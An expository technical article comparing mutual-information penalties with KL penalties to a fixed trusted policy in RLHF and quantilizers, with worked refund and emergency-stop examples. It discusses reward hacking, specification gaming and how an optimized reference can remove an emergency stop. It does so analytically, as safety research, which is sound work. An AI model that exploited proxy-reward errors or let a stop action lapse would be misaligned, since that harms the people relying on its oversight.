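# Mutual-information costs and KL penalties to a trusted policy: what each reference protects

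## Two penalties that differ in their reference policy

Many mathematical models of decision-making subtract a penalty from an agent's reward. The penalty is zero when the agent follows a reference pattern of behaviour and grows as the agent departs from it. Two research traditions measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence but use different references. In rate-distortion models, which draw on the theory of data compression, and in the closely related policy-compression models of cognitive science, the reference is the agent's own average behaviour, so it changes as the agent does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgements, the reference is typically a fixed copy of the model from before this training. Quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the better part of a trusted distribution of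 actions, also use a reference fixed in advance. The choice of reference determines which changes in behaviour are penalised, and therefore which kinds of harm the penalty can limit.

### Policies and proxy rewards

A state is the situation an agent acts in, and an action is something it can do there. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

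Suppose a software agent approves or refuses refund requests for a shop. The state is whether the customer has a receipt, and the two states are equally common. One policy approves 90% of requests with a receipt and 10% of those without. Averaging this policy over the states gives the marginal policy, p(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s), which is the overall probability of each action, regardless of state. In this example, the marginal probability of approval is 50%.

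A reward r(s,a) scores each action in each state. When the reward that designers can measure and optimize differs from what they want, it is a proxy reward. Suppose the shop scores its agent by customers' ratings, and an approval earns 1 and a refusal 0, whether or not the customer has a receipt. The shop wants to pay honest claims and turn down false ones, but the policy that earns the highest ratings approves everything. In RLHF the proxy is usually the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses different symbols for the reward model's score and the true reward, since the score can rise while the true reward does not.

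### KL divergence and mutual information

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, taken under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

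Suppose that before the software arrived, a cautious clerk approved one request in five at random and never looked at receipts. The clerk's policy, b, therefore has probability 0.2 for approving and 0.8 for refusing. When there is a receipt, the agent's divergence from b is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8), or about 1.65 bits. When there is none, the agent behaves much as the clerk did, and the divergence is only 0.05 bits. The average over the two states is 0.85 bits. The order of the policies matters because the average in each divergence is taken under the first policy. With a receipt, the clerk's divergence from the agent is 1.97 bits. If the agent gives any probability to an action that b never takes, its divergence from b is infinite.

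Mutual information is the same average with the marginal policy in the place of b:

I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ p)

The refund agent's marginal policy is an even split, so the term for each state is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), and I(S;A), the average over states, is 0.53 bits. It measures how strongly actions depend on states, or equivalently, how much an onlooker learns about the state from seeing only the action. It would be 1 bit if the agent approved every request with a receipt and refused every other, and zero if the agent used the same action probabilities in both states, whatever those probabilities were. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity policy complexity, as is common in cognitive science.

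### The shared objective and its solution

Both traditions look for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a weighted average divergence:

Σₛ p(s) [ Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a) − (1/β) KL(π(·|s) ‖ reference) ]

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature (a term from statistical physics), sets the exchange rate between reward and nats of divergence. Equivalently, one can cap the average divergence and maximize reward under that cap. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, start from the cap and obtain β as the multiplier that enforces it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, uses both forms, either holding the penalty weight constant or adjusting it during training to reach a chosen divergence.

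For a given reference the problem has an exact solution. Nothing then links one state to another, so it is enough to solve for a single state. The probabilities in that state must sum to one; attach a multiplier μ to this condition, differentiate with respect to π(a|s), and set the result to zero:

r(s,a) − (1/β) [log π(a|s) − log reference(a) + 1] + μ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(a|s) = log reference(a) + β r(s,a) + a constant, and the constant is the same for every action in the state. Taking exponentials and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one yields

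π(a|s) = reference(a) exp(β r(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing the output of language models, contains the same derivation for a reference that depends on the prompt, and adds that the objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is the only one.

The solution multiplies the reference's odds between two actions by exp(β × difference), where the difference is between the actions' rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference toward high-reward responses. With the clerk's b as reference and customers' ratings as reward, the refund agent's odds of approval start at one to four. It approves 20% of requests at β = 0, 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3, and the rate approaches 100% as β grows without limit. If the reference gives an action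 zero probability, the solution also gives it zero probability at every finite β, however high its reward.

When the agent can also optimize the reference, the formula still describes the best policy, but the reference in the formula now depends on that policy. Gottwald and Braun point out that the joint problem has no closed-form solution. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, alternates between solving for the policy and solving for the reference until both converge.

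Throughout, the penalty has weight 1/β, so a large β means strong optimization and a weak penalty. Genewein and Braun (2013) use this convention in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, as do Gottwald and Braun. Most work on language models uses β for the penalty weight itself, as does the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the exponential in the solution then becomes exp(r/β). With rewards on the same scale, a β of 0.1 under that convention is a β of 10 here. The slides for RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* use λ for the weight, with a note that practitioners often write β.

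Papers that use the same reference policy can still use opposite conventions for β. Wu and Sims multiply their mutual-information penalty by β, so β = 0 removes the penalty and leaves pure reward-seeking. In Genewein and Braun's version of the same problem, an agent whose β approaches zero stops responding to the state and chooses whatever earns the most on average across states. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) combines the two conventions in one derivation, where an objective with penalty weight 1/β precedes a solution containing exp(r/β). The safest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check what happens to the policy when β goes to zero.

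### What an optimized reference stops charging for

Let b be any reference that ignores the state, as the careless clerk's did. Inside the logarithm, multiply and divide by the marginal policy:

log [π(a|s) / b(a)] = log [π(a|s) / p(a)] + log [p(a) / b(a)]

Now average both sides over states and over the actions the policy takes in them. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The second involves only the action, so the average depends only on how often the agent takes each action overall, and it becomes the divergence of the marginal policy from b. The result is

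average KL(π ‖ b) = I(S;A) + KL(p ‖ b)

Information theorists call this identity the golden formula, and *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) gives a general statement of it. For the refund agent, the average divergence from the clerk is 0.85 bits, of which 0.53 bits are mutual information and 0.32 bits arise because the agent approves one request in two while the clerk approves one in five.

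KL(p ‖ b) is never negative and is zero only when b equals p, so the marginal policy gives the smallest penalty of all references that ignore the state. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, use this fact to show that an agent free to choose such a reference will choose its own marginal policy, which reduces the penalty to I(S;A).

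The missing term, KL(p ‖ b), penalized drift in average behaviour. If the refund agent comes to approve every request, its actions no longer depend on the state, so its mutual information is zero, and so is the penalty with an optimized reference. Its divergence from the clerk's policy, however, is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Approving every request also earns the highest possible reward under the customers' ratings, so with an optimized reference no value of β would give the agent a reason to avoid it.

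This derivation assumes that b ignores the state, but a language model's reference policy gives responses different probabilities depending on the prompt. The quantity in the second term, log [p(a) / b(a|s)], then varies with the state as well as the action, so its average is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative. Suppose the careless clerk is replaced by one who reads receipts and approves 90% of requests that have one and 10% of those that do not. An agent that copies this clerk exactly has zero divergence from the reference, but its mutual information is still 0.53 bits. A mutual-information penalty therefore penalizes the agent for telling the two kinds of customer apart, even where a trusted reference already does so and would let the agent do the same without penalty. So a KL penalty to a trusted language model is not, in general, the mutual-information penalty plus an additional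 penalty.

A conditional version of the identity does survive. Let the reference see some part x of the state, such as the type of product but not the receipt. Gottwald and Braun show that the best reference is then the agent's average behaviour among states that share the same x, and that the penalty becomes the conditional mutual information I(S;A|X), the dependence of actions on whatever the reference cannot see. The same algebra as before gives

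average KL(π ‖ b) = I(S;A|X) + average KL(p(·|x) ‖ b(·|x))

The first term shrinks as the reference receives more of the state. When the reference receives the full state, the first term is zero and the whole penalty is for drift, now measured state by state. That penalty remains if the reference is fixed, but a reference optimized with the full state would match the policy and reduce the penalty to zero. To prevent this, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained a reference alongside the policy and hid part of the state from it.

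Work on language models can easily blur this distinction. Tutunov and colleagues propose an objective whose reference is an optimized distribution over responses that ignores the prompt, which makes the penalty a mutual information. They then recover existing training methods by substituting references that depend on the prompt. One such reference is the frozen starting model in direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The algebra for the policy stays the same, but the penalty is no longer the mutual information between prompts and responses, so results about mutual information do not automatically apply to it.

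### Two reasons for the penalty

The optimized reference comes mainly from the study of agents with limited capacity to process information. Genewein and Braun treat a decision-maker as a channel from observations to actions that can carry only so many bits. Wu and Sims have in mind people and animals, whose perception, attention and working memory limit how finely they can fit their behaviour to circumstances. On this view, acting from habit takes little information processing and making exceptions takes more, so the agent's own average behaviour is the natural reference. This work assumes the reward is correct, so an agent with unlimited capacity would do best to ignore the penalty and maximize reward.

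In RLHF the reward itself is in doubt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences had already said that one purpose of its penalty was to keep the policy near the range where the learned reward is valid. More computing power does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a stronger optimizer is better at finding the errors. The reference therefore has to provide some assurance, which the proxy lacks, that ordinary behaviour under b seldom does harm. An average that the agent forms while optimizing the proxy provides no such assurance.

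In practice, the motives are less closely tied to the references than this suggests. The 2019 paper also used its penalty for other purposes, including keeping text coherent and on topic when human raters judged only style. A fixed reference also doesn't have to be a trusted policy. If it gives every action equal probability, the penalty only rewards randomness, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya credit that version with better exploration and robustness. Mutual-information penalties, in turn, have a use that has little to do with limited capacity. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) mentions that designers can use them to protect privacy by limiting what an agent's actions disclose about its state.

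## Rate-distortion theory and the optimized reference

### From compressing messages to choosing actions

The optimized reference comes from the theory of data compression. In 1959 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how few bits per symbol a sender needs if the receiver can tolerate some errors. Suppose nine symbols in ten of a long message are 0 and the rest are 1, in random order. An exact copy takes 0.47 bits per symbol, and a copy with 5% of its symbols wrong takes 0.18. If the receiver can tolerate 10%, the sender can send nothing, because a copy made up entirely of 0s is right nine times in ten.

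Shannon's rate-distortion theorem applies to any source and any measure of error, which he called distortion. Under the theorem, the fewest bits per symbol needed to keep average distortion within a limit equal the smallest mutual information between original and copy among all coding rules that meet the limit. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) states the theorem for senders who encode ever more symbols together, so an agent that handles its decisions one at a time may need more bits than the formula gives. The theorem becomes a model of decisions when the state is the original symbol, the action is the copy, and the distortion is the negative of the reward. The agent then seeks the highest reward for a given amount of mutual information.

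The economist Christopher Sims introduced this model to economics as rational inattention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, credit him with two ideas. The first is that people can look up far more than they can take in, so they must choose what to attend to. The second is that a modeller can leave that choice almost unrestricted and penalize only the mutual information it uses. Sims's 2003 model put a hard cap on the information, while much later work applies a constant penalty per bit, which corresponds to 1/β. One justification for a constant penalty is that if an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each with the same penalty, the total is roughly proportional to the mutual information.

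In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay solve the model for an agent with a finite list of actions. The agent first decides what to find out and then acts on what it has learned. They prove that an optimal agent never takes the same action after two different findings, because distinguishing those findings would add to its information cost without changing what it does. The probabilities of the actions in each state therefore describe the agent completely, and they follow the exponential formula with the marginal policy as reference. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the marginal policy's effect as a bias. The agent behaves as if (1/β) log p(a) were added to the reward of action a in every state. This term is negative or zero, and it lowers the reward more for actions that the agent takes less often overall.

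Genewein and Braun reached the same model from the side of the fixed reference. They begin with an agent that has some given default behaviour and pays for departing from it. They then ask which default would leave the agent best off on average over all the states it may meet. The answer is again the agent's own marginal policy. Matějka and McKay's version of the problem shows why such a default carries no assurance of safety. It removes the policy altogether and looks for the reference that maximizes

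(1/β) Σₛ p(s) log Σₐ p(a) exp(β r(s,a))

This expression depends only on the rewards, the state probabilities and β, so the optimal reference can contain no other information about which actions are harmful. Leibfried and Grau-Moya interpret this statistically, treating success as an observed event that becomes more probable as reward rises. The reference then acts as a prior over actions, and optimizing it means choosing the prior under which success is most probable.

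Policy compression is the same model in cognitive science, with the marginal policy standing for habit.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published the alternating method that bears their names in 1972, for problems about communication channels. For decisions, the algorithm starts from any policy π₀ that gives every action some probability and repeats two updates:

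pₘ(a) = Σₛ p(s) πₘ(a|s)

πₘ₊₁(a|s) = pₘ(a) exp(β r(s,a)) / Zₘ(s)

The first update averages the current policy over states to get a new reference. The second tilts that reference toward reward, separately in each state. Substituting the second into the first shows what happens to an action over a full round:

pₘ₊₁(a) = pₘ(a) × Σₛ p(s) exp(β r(s,a)) / Zₘ(s)

The sum on the right is an action's growth factor. A factor above 1 raises the action's probability in the reference, which lowers the penalty for choosing it in the next round. A factor below 1 has the opposite effect.

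Each update finds the best choice of one distribution while the other stays fixed, so the objective never falls. The updates could still stop at a poor solution if the objective had several peaks, but Gottwald and Braun point out that it has only one over the policy and the reference jointly. KL divergence is convex in its two arguments together, so an average of two policy–reference pairs scores at least as well as the average of their scores, which rules out a lower peak.

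Leibfried and Grau-Moya also prove how fast the algorithm converges. Their argument starts from the fact that averaging over states can only bring two policies closer together, so the divergence between their marginals is at most the average divergence between the policies themselves. From this they show that the best achievable value exceeds the value in round m by at most (1/β) times the average of log[πₘ₊₁(a|s) / πₘ(a|s)], taken under the optimal policy. When one adds up these bounds over M rounds, every intermediate policy cancels, and only the last and the first remain. The last policy's probabilities are at most 1, so

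average shortfall over M rounds ≤ (1/(Mβ)) Σₛ p(s) maxₐ log[1 / π₀(a|s)]

If the agent starts by choosing evenly among N actions, the right-hand side is log N / (Mβ), so the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/M. The objective never falls, so the latest round is at least as good as the average in the bound.

More than one policy may achieve the highest value. Matějka and McKay give the example of two actions that earn the same reward in every state, so the agent can divide its probability between them in any way. They add that whenever there are several solutions, the agent can drop at least one action without loss. The starting point also matters, because an action that starts at zero probability stays there.

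The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the reward of every action in every state, which is impractical when there are many actions. In *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) replaced the exact averages with learning from experience. Their agent draws a proposed action from its reference, accepts it with a probability that rises with its reward, and draws again after a rejection. Each accepted action shifts the reference slightly toward itself, so the reference is a habit in the ordinary sense, a slowly changing record of the actions the agent took. In simulations with ten actions and five environments, the reference approached the Blahut–Arimoto solution, more slowly for larger β.

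### An action suited to a rare state

Shannon's message becomes a decision problem if the agent must match its action to the state. Let one state have probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, with one action suited to each, and let a match earn 1 and a mismatch 0. To find when the agent uses the rare state's action at all, suppose first that the reference puts all its probability on the common action. Then Z is exp(β) in the common state and 1 in the rare one. If a sliver of probability now goes to the rare action, its growth factor is

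0.9 exp(−β) + 0.1 exp(β)

The rare action gains probability only if this exceeds 1. Writing x for exp(β) and multiplying through by x turns the condition into 0.1x² − x + 0.9 > 0, which factors as (x − 1)(0.1x − 0.9) > 0. Since x is above 1 for every positive β, the condition reduces to x > 9. For β up to ln 9, or about 2.2, the optimal agent never takes the rare action, even in the rare state.

Beyond the threshold the agent uses both actions, so both growth factors must equal 1. Solving these equations gives the rare action a reference probability of (0.1x − 0.9)/(x − 1). At β = 3 this is 5.8%, and the exponential formula then gives the rare action a probability of 55% in the rare state. With a fixed reference that gives each action probability one half, the rare action's probability in that state is x/(1 + x), or 95%. The table compares the two references at several values of β.

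| β | Rare action in the rare state, optimized reference | Rare action in the rare state, uniform reference | Rare action in the common state, optimized reference | Rare action in the common state, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 26% | 92% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 55% | 95% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The marginal policy handicaps the rare action, which explains the difference. At β = 3, the rare action starts 0.93 units of reward behind the common one in every state. A match in the rare state is worth 1, so the rare action comes out ahead there by only 0.07, and at this β the policy chooses it only slightly more than half the time.

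The habit forms over successive rounds of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Starting from a uniform reference at β = 3, the first policy chooses the rare action in the rare state 95% of the time. Because that state is rare, the next reference gives the action a probability of only 14%, and the policy's 95% falls to 76%, then 65%, then 60%, and eventually converges to 55%. The objective is 0.12 below its best possible value in the first round and 0.007 below in the second, well within Leibfried and Grau-Moya's bound. At β = 2, the rare action's probability keeps shrinking, eventually by about 14% a round, and approaches zero without ever reaching it.

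At β = 3, both agents match the state 95% of the time and earn the same average reward, but they make different mistakes. In a thousand decisions, the agent with the optimized reference misses the rare state about 45 times and takes the rare action needlessly about 3 times. For the agent with the uniform reference, these counts are about 5 and 43. The optimized reference achieves the same reward with 0.19 bits of divergence, compared with 0.72 for the uniform one, by shifting errors to the rare state, which contributes least to the average.

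### Actions that an agent never considers

The threshold is a case of a general rule. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, proved a test that separates the actions an optimal agent uses from those it drops. In terms of the growth factor, the test is

Σₛ p(s) exp(β r(s,a)) / Z(s) ≤ 1 for every action, with equality for every action the agent uses

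The inequality is needed because a policy can satisfy the two update equations without being optimal. Dean notes that choosing any single option with certainty satisfies them. In the matching problem, an agent that always takes the rare action is wrong nine times in ten, yet both updates leave its policy unchanged. That policy violates the inequality because the common action's growth factor is far above 1.

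Dean's lecture also treats the case where exactly one of several options is good, and gives a cutoff for an option's prior probability of being the good one. The agent never chooses an option below the cutoff and learns nothing about it. With two options and the rewards used here, the cutoff is 1/(1 + x), so an option with prior probability 0.1 is above it only when x exceeds 9, the same threshold as before. This is because an agent that looks into the state is right with probability x/(1 + x), whichever action it takes. If that is less than the 90% it can get by always taking the common action, it does better not to look.

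Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, connect this behaviour to the consideration set, the economic term for the options a person actually weighs. Earlier models often assumed such a set from the start. Caplin and colleagues show that the mutual-information penalty produces one without that assumption, and that its contents depend partly on the agent's beliefs about how likely each state is. In simple problems the set consists of the actions that look best on their own merits, but in richer ones whether an action belongs in the set depends on the other actions available.

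Matějka and McKay's commuter example shows that a dropped action can sometimes be the best one. The commuter can take a red bus or a blue bus, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), or a train that is always worth ½. All three are worth ½ on average. If the buses' speeds are negatively correlated, one of them is usually fast, so it is worth finding out which. At β = 2.5, by the test above, the commuter stops considering the train once the correlation falls below about −0.31. At that correlation, both buses are slow on roughly 17% of days, and the train would have been the best choice on those days.

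The same paper shows that adding an action to the menu can lead an agent to use one it had ignored. An agent may ignore an action that is useful only in an unlikely state, because the information cost of identifying the state exceeds the benefit of the action. If the menu gains a third action that is very good in one state and very bad in the other, the agent has more reason to find out the state. Once it knows the state, it uses the ignored action in the unlikely one. A designer therefore cannot conclude from one menu whether an agent will keep an action on another.

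The change can also be abrupt. Genewein and Braun gave an agent two equally likely tasks, a specialized action for each that earned 1 in its own task and 0 in the other, and a compromise that earned 0.7 in both. The agent used only the compromise when β was below about 1.8, and only the specialized actions when it was above. Actions can also disappear without being inferior. In another of their simulations, the agent drew patterns on a three-by-three grid, and one task gave full reward to any pattern with exactly four black cells. Of the 126 such patterns, the agent used only the nine that also earned full reward in another of its tasks. The other 117 worked equally well in the first task, but using them would have made the two tasks distinguishable from the agent's behaviour, which the penalty discourages.

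### If the dropped action is an emergency stop

Suppose the rare state is an emergency and the action suited to it is stopping a machine. With the rewards above and β at 2, the optimal agent never stops the machine. It could learn when there is an emergency, but the information penalty for doing so would exceed the reward gained by stopping. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention financial crises and pandemics as events for which rational inattention can explain why people and governments prepare too little.

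The rewards in the example are unusual for an emergency, however, because failing to stop is penalized no more than stopping needlessly. If stopping in an emergency is worth 5 units more than carrying on, and a needless stop still loses 1, the threshold falls from 2.2 to about 0.18. If it is worth more than 9, stopping is better on average, and the optimal agent keeps the stop at every β. Making emergencies rarer raises the threshold, but slowly. With the original rewards and an emergency of probability ε, the threshold is ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 6.9 for one emergency in a thousand decisions and 13.8 for one in a million. So a mutual-information penalty doesn't by itself make agents reckless about disasters, and an agent whose reward fully reflects the harm of a disaster will often keep the means to prevent it.

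The optimized reference is dangerous when the reward understates the cost of an accident. If customers' ratings or production figures are almost the same whether or not an accident is prevented, stopping appears to be rarely useful and to bring little benefit, so the optimized reference removes it. Matějka and McKay show that an agent never selects an action that another beats in every state, so if the proxy ranks carrying on above stopping in both states, the optimal agent never stops at any β. A reference that the agent cannot change would leave some chance of stopping, though possibly a small one. With a uniform reference, β = 3 and a proxy that gives carrying on 1 and stopping 0, the agent still stops 4.7% of the time.

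A fixed reference keeps the stop available only to the extent that it assigns probability to stopping. The uniform reference in the table does well in emergencies because it stops the machine half the time, which is too often to be practical. With a fixed reference that stops at random in 1% of cases, the agent at β = 3 stops in only 17% of emergencies, fewer than with the optimized reference. To protect the stop without many false alarms, a fixed reference must stop more often in emergencies than at other times.

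A designer might let an agent learn its reference under weak optimization, freeze it as a record of normal behaviour, and then raise β. If the learned reference gives the stop zero probability, no later increase in β or in the reward for stopping will restore it. Even an action that keeps some probability can be hard to reach for a sampling agent like Grau-Moya and Braun's. With the optimized reference at β = 3, such an agent needs on average 9.5 proposals to reach a decision in an emergency and 1.1 in normal conditions. With the uniform reference, it needs 1.9 in either state.

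### With a single state, the penalty vanishes

If an agent only ever faces one state, its average behaviour over states is its behaviour in that state, so p(a) = π(a|s) and I(S;A) is zero whatever the policy. The objective then reduces to expected reward. At any positive β, however small, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward action, or divides it among actions that tie. With a fixed reference b, the policy would stay close to b when β is small.

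In a single state, the restraint disappears over successive rounds of the algorithm because each new reference is the policy from the round before. Each round changes the policy only modestly relative to its reference, but the changes accumulate, and after M rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(Mβ r(a)). With two actions with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform π₀ and β = 1, the better action has probability 73% after one round and 99.3% after five.

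This is the extreme case of a result by Caplin and Dean, who prove that some optimal strategy uses no more actions than there are states, however many actions are available. The mutual-information penalty can therefore make an agent less sensitive to its circumstances, but it gives the agent no reason to maintain a variety of actions for its own sake.

### Sequential problems

So far, no decision has affected later ones. In many settings, an action also affects which state comes next, and the agent maximizes total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. A fixed reference changes little in the usual solution method, value iteration, which keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward obtainable from each state and repeatedly improves it, one state at a time. With a fixed reference, the improved policy in a state is the reference tilted by the immediate reward plus the discounted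 value of the next state, and it can be calculated without knowing the agent's choices in other states.

With an optimized reference, the penalty for an action in one state depends on how often the agent takes it in all the others. In the machine example, if stopping also became the right choice for a routine inspection, the agent would stop more often overall, which would lower the penalty for stopping and make the agent more likely to stop in emergencies. With a fixed reference, adding inspections would not change the policy in emergencies, provided the rewards that follow an emergency stayed the same.

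The marginal policy also depends on how often each state occurs, because it averages over the states that the agent visits. In a sequential problem, the agent's own policy influences those frequencies. In the matching example at β = 3, if the rare state's probability falls from 10% to 5%, the probability that the agent takes the suited action there falls from 55% to 5%, and at 4% the agent drops the action. An agent that learned to avoid most emergencies might therefore become less prepared for those it could not avoid. The effect would be weaker where a missed stop leads to large losses later, because the value of the next state then favours stopping.

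Leibfried and Grau-Moya remove the second dependence by assumption. Following earlier work by Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani, they compute the marginal policy with a state distribution that does not depend on the agent's behavior. They leave making this distribution match the states the agent actually visits to future work. The first dependence remains, so they improve the policy in all states together. For a given estimate V, they run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, replacing r(s,a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Once the policy and the reference converge, they update V and repeat the process.

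The O(1/M) rate applies to the inner procedure, with V held constant. The usual proofs that value iteration converges to a unique answer treat each state separately, so they do not carry over directly to the outer procedure. The evidence for convergence there is a small simulation in which value iteration with an optimized reference converged. The simulated agent moves on a 16-by-16 grid, losing 1 for every step and gaining 9 for reaching a corner. When β is small, and optimization therefore weak, an agent with a uniform reference wanders almost at random, while one with an optimized reference follows the best policy that ignores its position, which can favour moves toward the goal.

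Gottwald and Braun describe a related difficulty in systems where several agents act in turn, each with its own optimized reference and passing its output to the next. The objective still has a single peak when one agent's policy varies and the others stay fixed, so alternating updates still converge. But it can have several peaks when all the policies vary together, and the starting point can then determine which solution the system reaches. Convergence therefore no longer guarantees that a designer has found the best policy, or that a second run from a different start would drop the same actions.

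## What is proved for quantilizers and KL penalties to a fixed reference

The results for the optimized reference concern how much reward an agent earns and which actions it keeps. With a fixed reference, we can also prove limits on harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose a trusted policy b rarely causes some accident, and the agent is never more than a hundred times as likely as b to take any action. Then the agent causes the accident at most a hundred times as often as b does, even if nobody thought of that accident when writing the reward.

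### Choosing at random from the best of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system trying to make money on the stock market, whose reward ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the action with the highest proxy reward, however strange. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution b, and draws at random from what remains. If b describes a human trader, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes a trade the human might have made, drawn from the 1% that the proxy ranks highest.

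To define this exactly, hold the state fixed and write r(a) for the proxy reward. Let M be the reward at the cutoff, the lowest level for which b puts a total probability of at most q on actions scoring above it. The quantilizer's policy Q is then

Q(a) = b(a)/q if r(a) > M

Q(a) = 0 if r(a) < M

Actions that score exactly M share the remaining probability in proportion to b. The careless clerk, who approves one refund in five at random, shows why this rule is necessary. Approving ranks above refusing under the customers' ratings. When q = 0.5, approving fills two-fifths of the top half of the clerk's distribution, so the quantilizer approves 40% of requests and refuses the rest. When q is 0.2 or less, it approves every request. At q = 1 it copies the clerk, and as q approaches zero a quantilizer becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that b sometimes takes.

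### The cost bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the harm an action does beyond what the proxy records. It can be any function that is never negative, and the designers need not know it. By construction, Q(a) is at most b(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over actions gives

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ b(a) c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. Building the quantilizer doesn't require the cost function, so the same quantilizer satisfies the bound for every cost function. If the base and the cost vary with the state, the inequality holds in each state and therefore on average.

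Only a density-ratio bound can give this protection. If a policy P takes some action a* with probability above b(a*)/q, then a cost function that assigns 1 to a* and 0 to every other action has an expected cost under P of more than 1/q times its expected cost under b. A policy thus satisfies the cost bound for every cost function exactly when it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as b does.

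Taylor also proved that no policy within this limit earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. Let P be any such policy. The probabilities in P and Q both sum to 1, so subtracting M from every reward leaves the difference between their expected rewards unchanged:

Σₐ [Q(a) − P(a)] r(a) = Σₐ [Q(a) − P(a)] [r(a) − M]

No term on the right is negative. Above the cutoff, Q(a) equals its upper limit, so both brackets are at least zero. Below it, Q(a) is zero and r(a) is less than M, so neither bracket is positive. At the cutoff, the second bracket is zero. The expected value of r is therefore at least as high under the quantilizer as under P.

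MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough. A familiar objection to satisficing is that an agent can reach a good-enough result by building a maximizer. A quantilizer Q is at most 1/q times as likely as b to take any action, including building a maximizer. How well this bound protects against the objection therefore depends on how unlikely b is to build one.

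### What the base has to be trusted for

A quantilizer's expected cost can be as high as the base's expected cost divided by q. If b causes a $10 million accident once in 10,000 decisions, its expected cost is $1,000 per decision, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have an expected cost of up to $100,000 per decision. So b is trustworthy here only if its expected cost would still be acceptable after division by q, and being human or familiar doesn't guarantee that. If b is a learned imitation of trusted people, its expected cost includes the cost of the imitation's errors.

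Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this into a guarantee about true reward. If true reward is proxy reward minus a hidden cost, and the base's expected hidden cost is at most k, then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected proxy reward and the possible loss. Suppose the base's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005. The top fraction q then has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. It is about 0.5 at q = 1 and peaks at 0.9 at q = 0.1. Optimizing harder than that weakens the guarantee, to about 0.5 at q = 0.01, even though the expected proxy reward keeps rising.

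The condition that c is never negative excludes unrecorded benefits, and Carey shows that the guarantee depends heavily on this condition. If an action's unrecorded benefit can be as large as C, and k is now the base's average hidden loss net of hidden benefits, the guarantee falls by a further C(1 − q)/q. Suppose 99% of b's actions bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% a hidden loss of 99. The average hidden loss under b is zero. But if the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those actions and loses 99 every time. Taylor raised the same concern about ordinary human actions, whose distant consequences may be very good or very bad and cancel out only on average.

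Carey proves that policies other than quantilizers have better guarantees under other assumptions. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying b exactly. If neither is limited, only an exact copy of b has any guarantee. The case for a quantilizer is therefore strongest when the proxy can overstate an action's value by a lot but cannot understate it by much.

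### A one-in-a-million event under three rules

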